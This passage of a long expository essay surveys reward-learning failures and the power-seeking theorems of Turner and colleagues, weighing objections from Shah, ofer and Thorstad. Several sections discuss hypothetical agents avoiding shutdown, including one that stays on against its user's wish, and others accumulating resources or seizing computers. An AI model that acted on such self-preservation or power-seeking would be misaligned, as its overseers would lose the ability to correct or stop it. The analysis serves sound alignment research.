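This example shows clearly what an agent does when a means is rewarded, but it is weaker evidence that the reward came from human foresight. In this experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. Human labels had failed in this game, so the frozen model was probably trained on simulated labels, which follow the score and involve no foresight. The model may have learned to reward the ladder simply because climbing and scoring appeared in the same clips.

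Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When annotators kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down a loophole once the agent began using it. This worked in Atari games, where a person can easily see that an agent on a ladder is making no progress.

### Where the failure can occur

The three-state example has two properties that the authors think make an environment sensitive to conflation:

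- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The example needs both a long wait and an instrumental state where the agent can stay. If the wait were short, the agent would do better by going round. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental state, it couldn't collect the misplaced reward repeatedly.

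The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which both properties hold. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, and the intervals then get longer. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts would probably favour these short successes. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the optimal policy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A well-meaning company would notice and correct this, as the paper says, but the therapist might then settle on some other intermediate step.

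The paper's strangest example is an agent whose user wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have a high value, so a conflated proxy gives some reward for them, and the agent may stay on to keep taking them. The paper describes this as self-preservation pursued as an end in itself, though strictly the proxy rewards the steps, and staying on is a means of collecting more of that reward. Either way, the agent avoids shutdown because of an error in its reward, whereas in Omohundro's argument even a chess robot with a perfect reward has a reason to avoid it.

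The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to future work. The paper also calls its definition too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

### Reward shaping

Engineers have long rewarded intermediate steps on purpose, a practice called *reward shaping*. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may rarely get there by chance, so extra rewards along the way can speed up learning. But they can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting the reward for each approach without ever arriving.

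Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The agent in effect receives the potential of each state it enters and pays it back on leaving. Over T steps almost everything cancels, and the discounted total comes to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term vanishes as T grows, and the second is the same for every policy. The shaping therefore cannot change which policy is optimal.

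In the three-state example, the designer could give the instrumental state a potential of 5 and the others 0. For a very far-sighted agent, with γ close to 1, entering that state adds 5 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 5, and staying adds almost nothing. The average reward is still about 1.90 for a full round and about −1 for staying, so the agent moves on.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, can change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential-based shaping avoids this, but in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. It may not save much time either. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, it barely sped up learning on a humanoid robot, though the results depended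 less on the size of the extra rewards.

Potential-based shaping also explains why a related study of preference learning reached a more optimistic conclusion. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Under that assumption, the standard method learns each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Using the exact advantage as a reward is equivalent to shaping with V\* as the potential, so the optimal policies stay the same.

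This account of human choice and Marklund and Van Roy's predict the same choices between one-step clips that start in the same state, if each action has only one possible outcome. The agent's behavior then depends on whether the learner attaches the number to the state the agent reaches or to the action it takes. If the number is a reward attached to the state, the agent receives it again for every step it stays. An advantage is never above zero, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. In practice, though, a system learns the advantage only approximately. Knox and colleagues show that the damage from such errors depends on the reward available from loops, so an agent may again end up going in circles.

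### When more detail adds a terminal goal

A robot that charges its battery only so that it can clean will leave the charger once the battery is full. If the owner replaces the battery with a power cable, the robot will have no reason to visit the charger at all. But a robot that is also rewarded for charging will keep visiting, whether or not that still helps it clean. The added reward turns charging from an instrumental goal into a terminal one. An observer who knows only that the robot's job is cleaning would not predict the unnecessary visits.

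This makes it harder to fix a proxy by adding the attributes it omits. The designer also has to ask whether each added attribute would be worth having if it led to nothing else. For example, clean floors would be, but a charged battery wouldn't. In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto similarly advise against using rewards to tell an agent how to achieve what its designer wants.

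The amount of detail still matters. In their later work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe when a highly capable agent optimises it. The bound grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome and with the number of safe alternatives the proxy must cover in case any particular outcome is unattainable. They suggest that a coding agent's proxy could need millions or billions of terabytes of information.

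That estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the simplest version of their model gives a bound of about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A proxy can also fail even when it contains enough information. In the three-state example, someone who knew the transition probabilities could work backwards from V\* and recover the true reward, up to a constant, but an agent that simply maximises V\* stays at the instrumental state and earns −1 per step.

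## Theorems that predict instrumental goals without knowing the reward

The neighbour watching the household robot through the window guesses that it will recharge, whatever its job is. Turner and colleagues turned such guesses into theorems. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. A small game shows how this counting works and where it fails.

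### The candy game

An agent begins in a state called *start*, where it can take candy or wait. If it takes the candy, it stays in that state forever. If it waits, it must then choose between chocolate and a hug, and it stays forever in the state it chooses. The game has five states (start, candy, wait, chocolate and hug), and every move has only one possible result.

This is a rewardless MDP, with finitely many states and actions and no fixed discount rate.

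A policy's *visit distribution* is like its occupancy measure, but it counts visits to states only, not to pairs of states and actions. A visit t steps away counts as γ^t. Three visit distributions are possible from start:

| Plan | Start | Candy | Wait | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the candy | 1 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then chocolate | 1 | 0 | γ | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
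| Wait, then hug | 1 | 0 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

With γ = 0.9, the candy plan has 1 discounted visit to start and 9 to candy. The chocolate plan has 1 to start, 0.9 to wait and 8.1 to chocolate. Each plan's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

The value of a plan is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state. Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for candy, 0.1 for wait, 0.7 for chocolate, 0.2 for the hug and 0 for start. At γ = 0.9, the candy plan is worth 5.4 and the chocolate plan 5.76, so the agent waits for the chocolate. At γ = 0.5, the candy plan is worth 0.6 and the chocolate plan 0.4, so it takes the candy.

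### Optimality probability and POWER

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can treat them as random. The *optimality probability* of an action is the chance that a reward function drawn from the observer's distribution has an optimal policy that takes this action. Suppose the observer draws the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, waiting one step hardly matters, and the agent goes to whichever of candy, chocolate and hug has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

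A less patient agent is less predictable. Waiting beats candy when

(1 − γ) × (reward for wait) + γ × (the better of chocolate and hug)

exceeds the reward for candy. The candy's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of the expression above, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. That gives 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step, 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and 2/3 in the limit.

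Turner and colleagues also wanted a measure of power. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's optimal value from a state measures how well it can achieve one goal, so they average that value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over the observer's distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it gets there. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

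At candy, the agent has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. At wait, it can pick the better of two draws. The expected maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so its POWER is 2/3. Both figures hold at every discount rate. At start, POWER approaches 3/4 for a far-sighted agent, which can pick the best of three draws.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to a state with higher expected POWER, so waiting is power-seeking compared with taking the candy. But when a far-sighted agent waits, its POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and its next move lowers it to 1/2. Every agent in this game uses up all its options within two moves. The definition only compares actions available at the same moment, and it doesn't imply that the agent accumulates anything.

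Moves that the agent can quickly undo have little effect on its POWER. If it can step from one state to another and back with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

An older measure, *empowerment*, in simple worlds equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in n steps. Someone has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result keeps changing with whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead.

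One weakness of POWER is that it depends on the distribution of rewards. If the observer is certain that candy has a reward of 1 and everything else 0, candy has a POWER of 1 and wait has a POWER of 0. A sceptic could reasonably object that the 2/3 came from assuming independent uniform rewards, which few real tasks have.

### One reward function and its permutations

The main advance in the later versions of the paper was to do without that assumption. Take a single reward function that gives 3 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, and suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over the long run. The rewards for start and wait then make no difference. There are six ways to assign the three numbers to the three treats:

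| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is optimal in four of the six. This is 2/3 again, but without any assumption about which rewards are likely. Replacing the 3 with 1,000 would not change the result.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among all the states. With five states and five different rewards, the orbit has 120 members, and waiting is optimal for 80 of them.

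Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting within orbits. They say action a is at least as good as action b for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make a strictly better as make b strictly better. Ties don't count. For example, the function that gives 1 for candy and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of five members. One makes candy strictly better, two make waiting strictly better, and two (with the 1 at start or wait) are ties because every plan averages 0.

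This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. The theorems therefore also give conditions under which the reverse claim is false, which guarantees a strict majority in some orbits, though not in all. For example, if every state has the same reward, every action is optimal, so there is no strict majority.

An observer's beliefs about the reward function form a probability distribution, and these distributions have orbits too, because swapping states turns one into another. The independent uniform distribution stays the same under every swap, so it is the only member of its orbit. A claim that holds for most distributions in every orbit must therefore hold for this one, which makes the earlier calculation for the far-sighted agent a special case of the orbit result.

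### Why one swap is enough

The proof starts with any reward function that makes candy strictly the best choice for an agent that maximises average reward. Candy must then have a higher reward than both chocolate and the hug. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate gives chocolate the highest reward, so waiting becomes strictly best.

Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different candy-first functions can't turn into the same wait-first function. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many wait-first functions as candy-first ones.

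The reverse argument fails. If candy has reward 2, chocolate 1 and the hug 3, waiting is best. Waiting is still best after swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate, because the hug still has 3 and the candy branch has nothing to match it.

One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of a second set if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into a subset of the first. The same swap turns every reward function that makes the second set strictly better into one that makes the first set strictly better.

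A second swap in the candy game, between candy and the hug, produces another batch of wait-first functions. None of them is in the first batch, because the hug has the highest reward instead of chocolate. Wait-first functions therefore outnumber candy-first ones by at least two to one. With n treats behind the wait state, the ratio would be at least n to one.

Turner and colleagues left open whether more such swaps always guarantee a stronger tendency. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gave lower bounds on the tendency's strength and showed that the proportion grows with the power at stake.

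### Keeping options open at any discount rate

So far the argument has relied on a far-sighted agent. Suppose instead that γ = 0.5 and the rewards 0, 90, 97, 99 and 100 are assigned to the five states in any order. Taking the candy is now optimal for 70 of the 120 permutations. Waiting is worth the average of the reward for wait and the higher of the rewards for chocolate and hug, and a single very low reward lowers an average sharply. With these numbers, that happens often enough to outweigh the advantage of having an extra choice.

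Proposition 6.9 in the paper covers every discount rate, but it requires a closer match between the two branches. The candy game doesn't meet that requirement because the candy plan visits two states and the chocolate plan visits three. Swapping states can't change how many a plan visits. The game would qualify if the candy came in a box that took one step to open. "Box, then candy" would have the same timing as "wait, then chocolate", so swapping box with wait and candy with chocolate would turn one visit distribution into the other.

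Let a and b be two actions in a state s, and suppose that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after b. The proposition has two parts, which hold for every γ from 0 to 1:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking b, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as b for most distributions over bounded rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states that follow a and b only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as b for most distributions.

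For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the reverse claims fail if a also allows a plan outside the copy that is the unique best for some reward function. In the boxed version of the game, waiting for the hug is such a plan. Some plans can never be the unique best. For instance, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward.

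The tendency to keep options open can also produce behavior that most people would describe as careful. Turner and colleagues consider a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. The proposition suggests that the robot will tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it would leave fewer options.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

Few realistic environments contain exact copies of this kind. Theorem 6.13 has a weaker condition, but covers only agents that maximise average reward, the case γ = 1. Average reward depends only on the agent's long-run behaviour, which a *recurrent state distribution* describes by giving the share of time the agent spends in each state. The candy game has three: always candy, always chocolate and always the hug.

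Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent state distributions, or long-run outcomes, that the agent can reach from its current state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no state that appears in either set also appears in any other long-run outcome that is uniquely best for some reward function. Then, for most distributions over rewards, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also has an outcome beyond that copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

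Chocolate and hug contain a copy of candy and share no state with it, so the original candy game meets the condition without a box. *From single choice to successive choices* summarizes this work and emphasizes its restriction to average reward. The general result about having more options holds for every distribution only if the agent ignores any reward it collects along the way.

Chance events can also break the match. Suppose there is a 1% risk that the shop closes while the agent waits, leaving it with nothing for ever. The chocolate plan now gives a 99% chance of chocolate and a 1% chance of nothing. No swap of states turns guaranteed candy into that mixture, so the theorem no longer applies. With independent uniform rewards, waiting is still optimal about 66.5% of the time, but for sufficiently lopsided rewards most permutations make candy optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge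 that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other such state, then for most reward functions, optimal policies for average reward are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the first state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim fails.

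The cleaning robot's four-state house shows why the third state matters. In the long run, the robot can only be cleaning the kitchen or off. Swapping the rewards for these two states turns each reward function that keeps the robot running into one that makes it shut down, and vice versa. If the two rewards differ, half of the permutations favour each state, so the house gives no reason to expect the robot to avoid the loose cable. Adding a second room where it could clean for ever would raise the share of permutations that keep it running to 2/3. With 1,000 such rooms, the share would be 1,000/1,001.

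The corollary concerns only where an agent ends up. A robot could stop forever in the exact centre of a room, but the corollary implies that under most reward functions, it won't. It may still cross that spot on its way elsewhere. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave that state. An agent that ends up elsewhere must never have been shut down, so optimal policies for average reward tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

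Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score. If a ghost is immediately to the left, going left leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while going right keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. The optimal policy therefore doesn't go left for most reward functions, although few of these functions resemble the real score.

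The argument treats being off as one state among many, and a different description of the same situation could change the count.

### When more POWER is a detour

Optimal agents don't always head for states with more POWER, though Turner at first thought they did. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), he explained the mistake with a story that Rohin Shah, one of his co-authors, had suggested.

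A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterward. Suppose that only the careers carry a reward, that the three rewards are independent and uniform, and that the student is very slightly impatient. Trade school has POWER close to 3/4 because it leaves all three careers open, while college leaves two open and has POWER close to 2/3. Although trade school has more POWER, the best career requires college for 2/3 of reward functions, and the student should then go there directly because trade school would only delay the reward.

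The two measures diverge because POWER is an average of how well an agent can do from a state, whereas optimality probability is how often that state lies on the best route. The paper proves this in an appendix, using an abstract environment with the same four figures.

The original error concerned a theorem that linked the two measures. In Shah's summary, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. In the candy game, a far-sighted agent's POWER at start is 3/4, and each treat contributes 1/4, because each is best with probability 1/3 and has an expected reward of 3/4 when it is. Chocolate and the hug together contribute twice as much as candy, so they are at least as likely to be optimal. But calculating these contributions requires already knowing that each treat is best with probability 1/3, which is the kind of fact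 the theorem was supposed to predict.

Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. TurnTrout replied that the proofs were sound as far as he knew, but that he had misread what they implied. He still thought there was a good chance of proving that agents tend to seek states that give them more control, given where they start.

The version that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, shows that this isn't a general law, because an action can lead to more POWER for most reward functions without being optimal for most of them. A narrower result holds when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends both to give more POWER and to be optimal. This result doesn't cover the student's choice, because both options can lead to the college careers.

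### Resources and other people

Shutdown avoidance is only one item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents, which they call an extrapolation from their results. Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this conjecture. The objection seems right, because acquiring a resource can be a detour, as trade school can.

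Suppose the candy game also has a coin one step out of the way, and an agent that fetches it can buy cake or choose any of the other three treats. If only the treats carry rewards, fetching the coin takes a far-sighted agent to a state with a POWER of about 4/5, compared with 2/3 for waiting and 1/2 for taking the candy. Fetching the coin therefore seeks more POWER than either of the other first moves, but a slightly impatient agent would do it only when cake is the best treat, which is true of about a quarter of reward functions. If every treat cost a coin, almost every reward function would make the agent fetch it. The theorems don't show which case is closer to that of an AI system deciding whether to acquire money or computers, because that depends on what those resources make possible and what the system could do without them.

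Harm to others is even further from what the theorems cover. An MDP has one agent and represents other people only as part of the rules for how states change. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies take POWER from others. Thorstad points out that an agent whose goal is to save the whales will also want to be in a good position to achieve it. Knowing that an agent keeps its options open is therefore not enough to tell whether doing so harms anyone.

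The theorems also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that the agent plays perfectly. Because power is defined in terms of perfect play, everyone who can buy a lottery ticket oddly counts as able to win, as some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues sketch an alternative that averages over the policies an agent would actually find. By that measure, an agent can also gain power by learning more about its environment.

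### Most reward functions and one agent

An observer can show that waiting is optimal for most reward functions without knowing any part of the agent's reward. The observer does need to know a lot about the environment, including which states exist, where each move leads and which moves are irreversible. Usually the observer must also know that the agent is far-sighted. However, Tarsney, using a more abstract model, concludes that an observer can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its terminal goals.

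A prediction about a particular agent does depend on its reward. Thorstad describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything else. It shuts itself down, although most permutations of its values would keep it running. Likewise, if the observer of the candy game learns that candy has the highest reward, the prediction reverses, and the agent takes the candy at every discount rate.

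The observer can make that prediction for a far-sighted agent by knowing only whether candy ranks above both chocolate and the hug, without knowing the whole reward function. An observer who starts by assuming independent uniform rewards gives candy a 1/3 probability of ranking highest. Any evidence that raises this probability above 1/2 makes taking the candy the better guess.

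## How the description of the world changes the predicted goals

An observer can use Turner and colleagues' theorems without knowing any of an agent's rewards, but they assume that the reward depends on which state the agent is in. If the reward may depend on other things, the prediction can get stronger, disappear or reverse, even in the same environment.

### Rewards over whole histories

A *history* is the full record of what an agent has observed and done. Rohin Shah used rewards over histories to question a common argument, similar to Omohundro's, that capable agents will have coherent preferences, and so will maximise expected utility and pursue instrumental goals. He objected that every policy maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to each action the policy would choose after a given history and 0 to every other action, so the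 policy gets the highest possible score at every step.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any observed behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent might rank that particular history above all others. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing exactly what it does.

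Omohundro's traveller, who keeps going round the same three cities, is irrational only if the traveller's preferences are about which city to be in. Someone who cares about the whole route may enjoy every leg. Shah also points out that in a world without chance, the theorem behind expected utility requires little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, which implies nothing about whether an agent will avoid shutdown or seek resources.

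Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but the argument from coherence needs another premise, that the agent cares about outcomes. Critics reply that training makes this premise true, because a developer who rewards a system for later results will train it not to go round in circles. That seems a good reason to expect instrumental goals in systems trained this way, but it depends on what developers reward rather than on coherence.

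Shah's construction shows only that twitching is optimal for *some* reward function, and Turner later worked out what happens for most of them. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the agent always has the same number of actions, and each history, which includes the agent's own actions, can have its own reward. Every first action then leads to the same number of histories. Swapping the rewards of the histories that follow two first actions turns every reward function that favours one action into one that favours the other, so neither action is optimal more often. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching.

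### Two buttons in the candy game

In the original candy game, waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions if the agent is far-sighted. Suppose the candy now comes with two buttons. Neither has any effect, but the agent must press one of them, and a log records which. There are four possible histories:

- candy, then the left button
- candy, then the right button
- wait, then chocolate
- wait, then the hug

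If each history has its own reward, the highest reward is equally likely to belong to any of the four. Two of them start with candy, so waiting is now optimal for only half of the reward functions. The buttons also raise the POWER of the candy state from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as that of waiting. With three buttons, waiting would be optimal for 2/5 of reward functions, and with 98 buttons for 2%, even though the agent would get the same candy in every case.

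The log changes the prediction only if the observer assumes that rewards can depend on it. If the observer assumes that rewards ignore the log, the two candy histories always have the same reward, and the share for waiting goes back to 2/3.

Counting within orbits does not avoid this problem. For example, a reward function that ignores the log might give 3 to both candy histories, 2 to chocolate and 1 to the hug. There are 12 ways to arrange these numbers among the four histories. Only two of them ignore the log, and these give both 3s to the candy histories. Another two give both 3s to the histories that follow waiting. The other eight give one 3 to each move's histories, which makes the two first moves equally good, so neither move is better in a majority of arrangements.

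### Can any environment be unrolled into a tree?

A reader called ofer raised this objection in a comment on Turner's posts, using the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, no branch offers more POWER than another. The modeller could then seemingly make the predicted goals appear or disappear by choosing what to include in the state.

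Turner had once thought so too. He replied in *MDPs are not subjective*, also published as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, that the model follows from how the system is built and how its environment behaves. A real system receives observations in some format, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and sends out actions in some format, such as numbers from 1 to 10. If its next observation depends only on its current observation and latest action, these two formats and the environment's actual behavior determine which states exist and where each action leads.

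Turner rejects the suggestion that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is secretly 5 googolplex different states, calling it a testable but false claim about the encoding. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) He concedes that if it were true, and reward functions could tell those states apart, most optimal policies would let the ghost kill Pac-Man at once.

Another reader objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. Turner agreed that different architectures can lead to different predictions, but said that each architecture leads to a definite one. The model is objective once the system exists, and an observer can be uncertain about the architecture as about any other fact. This is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, but to predict the system's goals, the observer must also find out what the system observes and whether its observations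 include a record of its own actions.

Such records are common. ofer gives the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer has closed the window, every sequence of messages leads to a different state. Turner agreed that this setting has no convergent instrumental goals, since nothing that happens in the world can stop the chatbot from adding text. But ofer pointed out that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might do best by writing something that takes control of computers. Both claims can be true, because ofer was considering one particular reward and Turner was considering all possible rewards over the text.

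A sufficiently detailed description of the physical world may contain a log of the agent's actions even if nobody keeps one. In a deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, the positions of all the atoms usually reveal everything the agent has done. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect those positions, whereas an action log would have to keep recording the choices of an agent that no longer has a body. So ofer suggested sealing the robot in a box instead of destroying it, so that it can still move things around inside but can't affect anything outside. If every arrangement of the box's contents counts as a separate state, the sealed robot may have as many possible futures as a free one.

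### Dreamland

Thorstad has a similar argument against the theorems. He starts from an environment in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown state, and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless dream, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any dream to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

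Changing the description of the world can greatly change the predicted goals. The far-sighted cleaning robot with 1,000 rooms prefers its single off state under only one permutation in 1,001. If 9,000 dreams replace that state, and the robot can stay in any of them, it prefers to dream under 90% of permutations.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dreams are and value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer. But if 9,000 dreams can count for no more than one shutdown state, then shutdown being a single state gives us little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

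The reply about encodings works if Dreamland exists only in a theorist's diagram, but not if engineers build it and the agent can tell the dreams apart. In that case, Turner's concession about the 5 googolplex screens applies, and he has to accept that most reward functions over those observations favour dreaming.

Accepting this is less damaging than Thorstad suggests, because building Dreamland doesn't change the reward of an existing agent. A robot rewarded for clean floors gets no reward for counting sheep, however many sheep there are, so it will stay out. Dreamland would therefore be a poor safety measure. But this defence also weakens the original count, because if the robot is indifferent between 9,000 dreams, it might also be indifferent between 1,000 rooms.

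Suppose the reward distinguishes every room but only ten kinds of dream. Dreaming is best under 10 in 1,010 assignments of rewards, or about 1%. If the reward also distinguishes only four kinds of room, dreaming is best under 10 in 14, or about 71%, even though the robot's observations are the same. The encoding determines which differences a reward could depend on, but to make the prediction, we also need some idea of which of those differences affect the reward.

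Turner could reasonably say that people are more likely to reward robots for what happens in kitchens than for the contents of dreams. That would restore the prediction, but only by using information about the reward.

### Rewards on observations and rewards that add up

To see what sort of information is enough to predict an agent's goals, Turner compared rewards over histories that include actions, rewards over observations alone, and rewards that add up from one state to the next. A longer version of the candy game shows how these differ.

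The agent chooses one of two shops and has to stay there for three days, pressing one of the shop's two buttons each day. In the candy shop, both buttons dispense candy. In the other shop, one button dispenses chocolate and the other gives a hug. The table shows how many different futures in each shop could be the unique best, and how often the best future is in the chocolate-and-hug shop if each of these futures is equally likely to be the best.

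| What the reward depends on | Candy shop | Other shop | Other shop is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treat each day, added up | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of treats | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of treats and button presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

When rewards add up, a mixture of chocolate and hugs is never better than having the better treat every day, so only two of the eight futures in the other shop matter, whereas all eight matter when each sequence of treats has its own reward. Over ten days, the share for the other shop would stay at 2/3 if rewards add up, but rise to 1,024/1,025 if each sequence has its own reward. If button presses count too, the share remains 1/2.

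If rewards depend on observations alone, the predicted instrumental goal is control over future observations. An agent that has been shut down can no longer influence what it observes, so it has only one possible sequence of observations, like the agent in the candy shop. But the agent may not care about much beyond its own sensors. Turner imagined rewarding a warehouse robot for its camera images and thought it would probably get stuck looking at some high-scoring wall. Such a robot would have a reason to protect its view of the wall, but not necessarily to acquire a larger warehouse. The prediction also no longer holds if the observations show the agent's last action. A small light above each button, showing which was pressed last, would be enough to move the agent from the second row of the table to the third.

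Additive rewards lead to a weaker prediction here, but they give an agent a more familiar reason to keep operating. Something that earned a reward today can usually earn it again tomorrow, so the agent benefits from keeping itself and the source of the reward in working order. This requires states that can recur. In the fully unrolled tree, the log gets longer with every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. Adding up rewards that differ for every log would therefore not favour either shop.

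### Simple rewards

Another approach allows rewards over histories but expects them to be simple. A reward function could give an unrelated number to every sequence of button presses, but no one would write it down. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, limits its definition to goals that a program of 20 to 1,000 bits can express and that a realistic amount of computing power can evaluate and pursue. A strategy is convergent if the best plans an agent could find would include it for at least 90% of these goals, a threshold the entry describes as arbitrary.

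This restriction excludes nearly all rewards over long logs. Ten presses of two buttons can produce 1,024 logs, and there are 2^1,024 ways to give each log a reward of 0 or 1. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so they can compute fewer than one in 8 million of these reward functions. This was roughly ofer's argument that an unread blog shouldn't affect what we predict about most goals.

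Turner wasn't convinced that simplicity would have this effect, because some rewards that depend on the log are also very simple. "Press the left button every time" takes only a few words to state, and so does a reward that is the same whatever happens, which makes every policy optimal. The result depends on how common such goals are among simple programs and on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for reading the log would make these goals even shorter. Arbital relies on intuition here and doesn't calculate the share.

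Its central example of an instrumental goal is acquiring resources, which Omohundro had already listed. Even a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed could use matter and energy to build a fortress around the button.

Arbital also warns that a strategy must be compared with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. Paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco will get you there, but it isn't sensible if another seller charges $400. "Acquire resources" is so general that few alternatives could beat it for most goals. "Mine them with pickaxes" is much easier to beat, so it is a weaker prediction even though it would also help with many goals.

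### Resources that an agent can use anywhere

Turner and colleagues could only conjecture that optimal agents accumulate resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of this claim by assuming more about the structure of the world and of the agent's utility.

The model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region and divides its resources among them. Resources determine which actions are possible, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of one number for each region, and each number depends only on that region's final state. Utility doesn't include resources directly.

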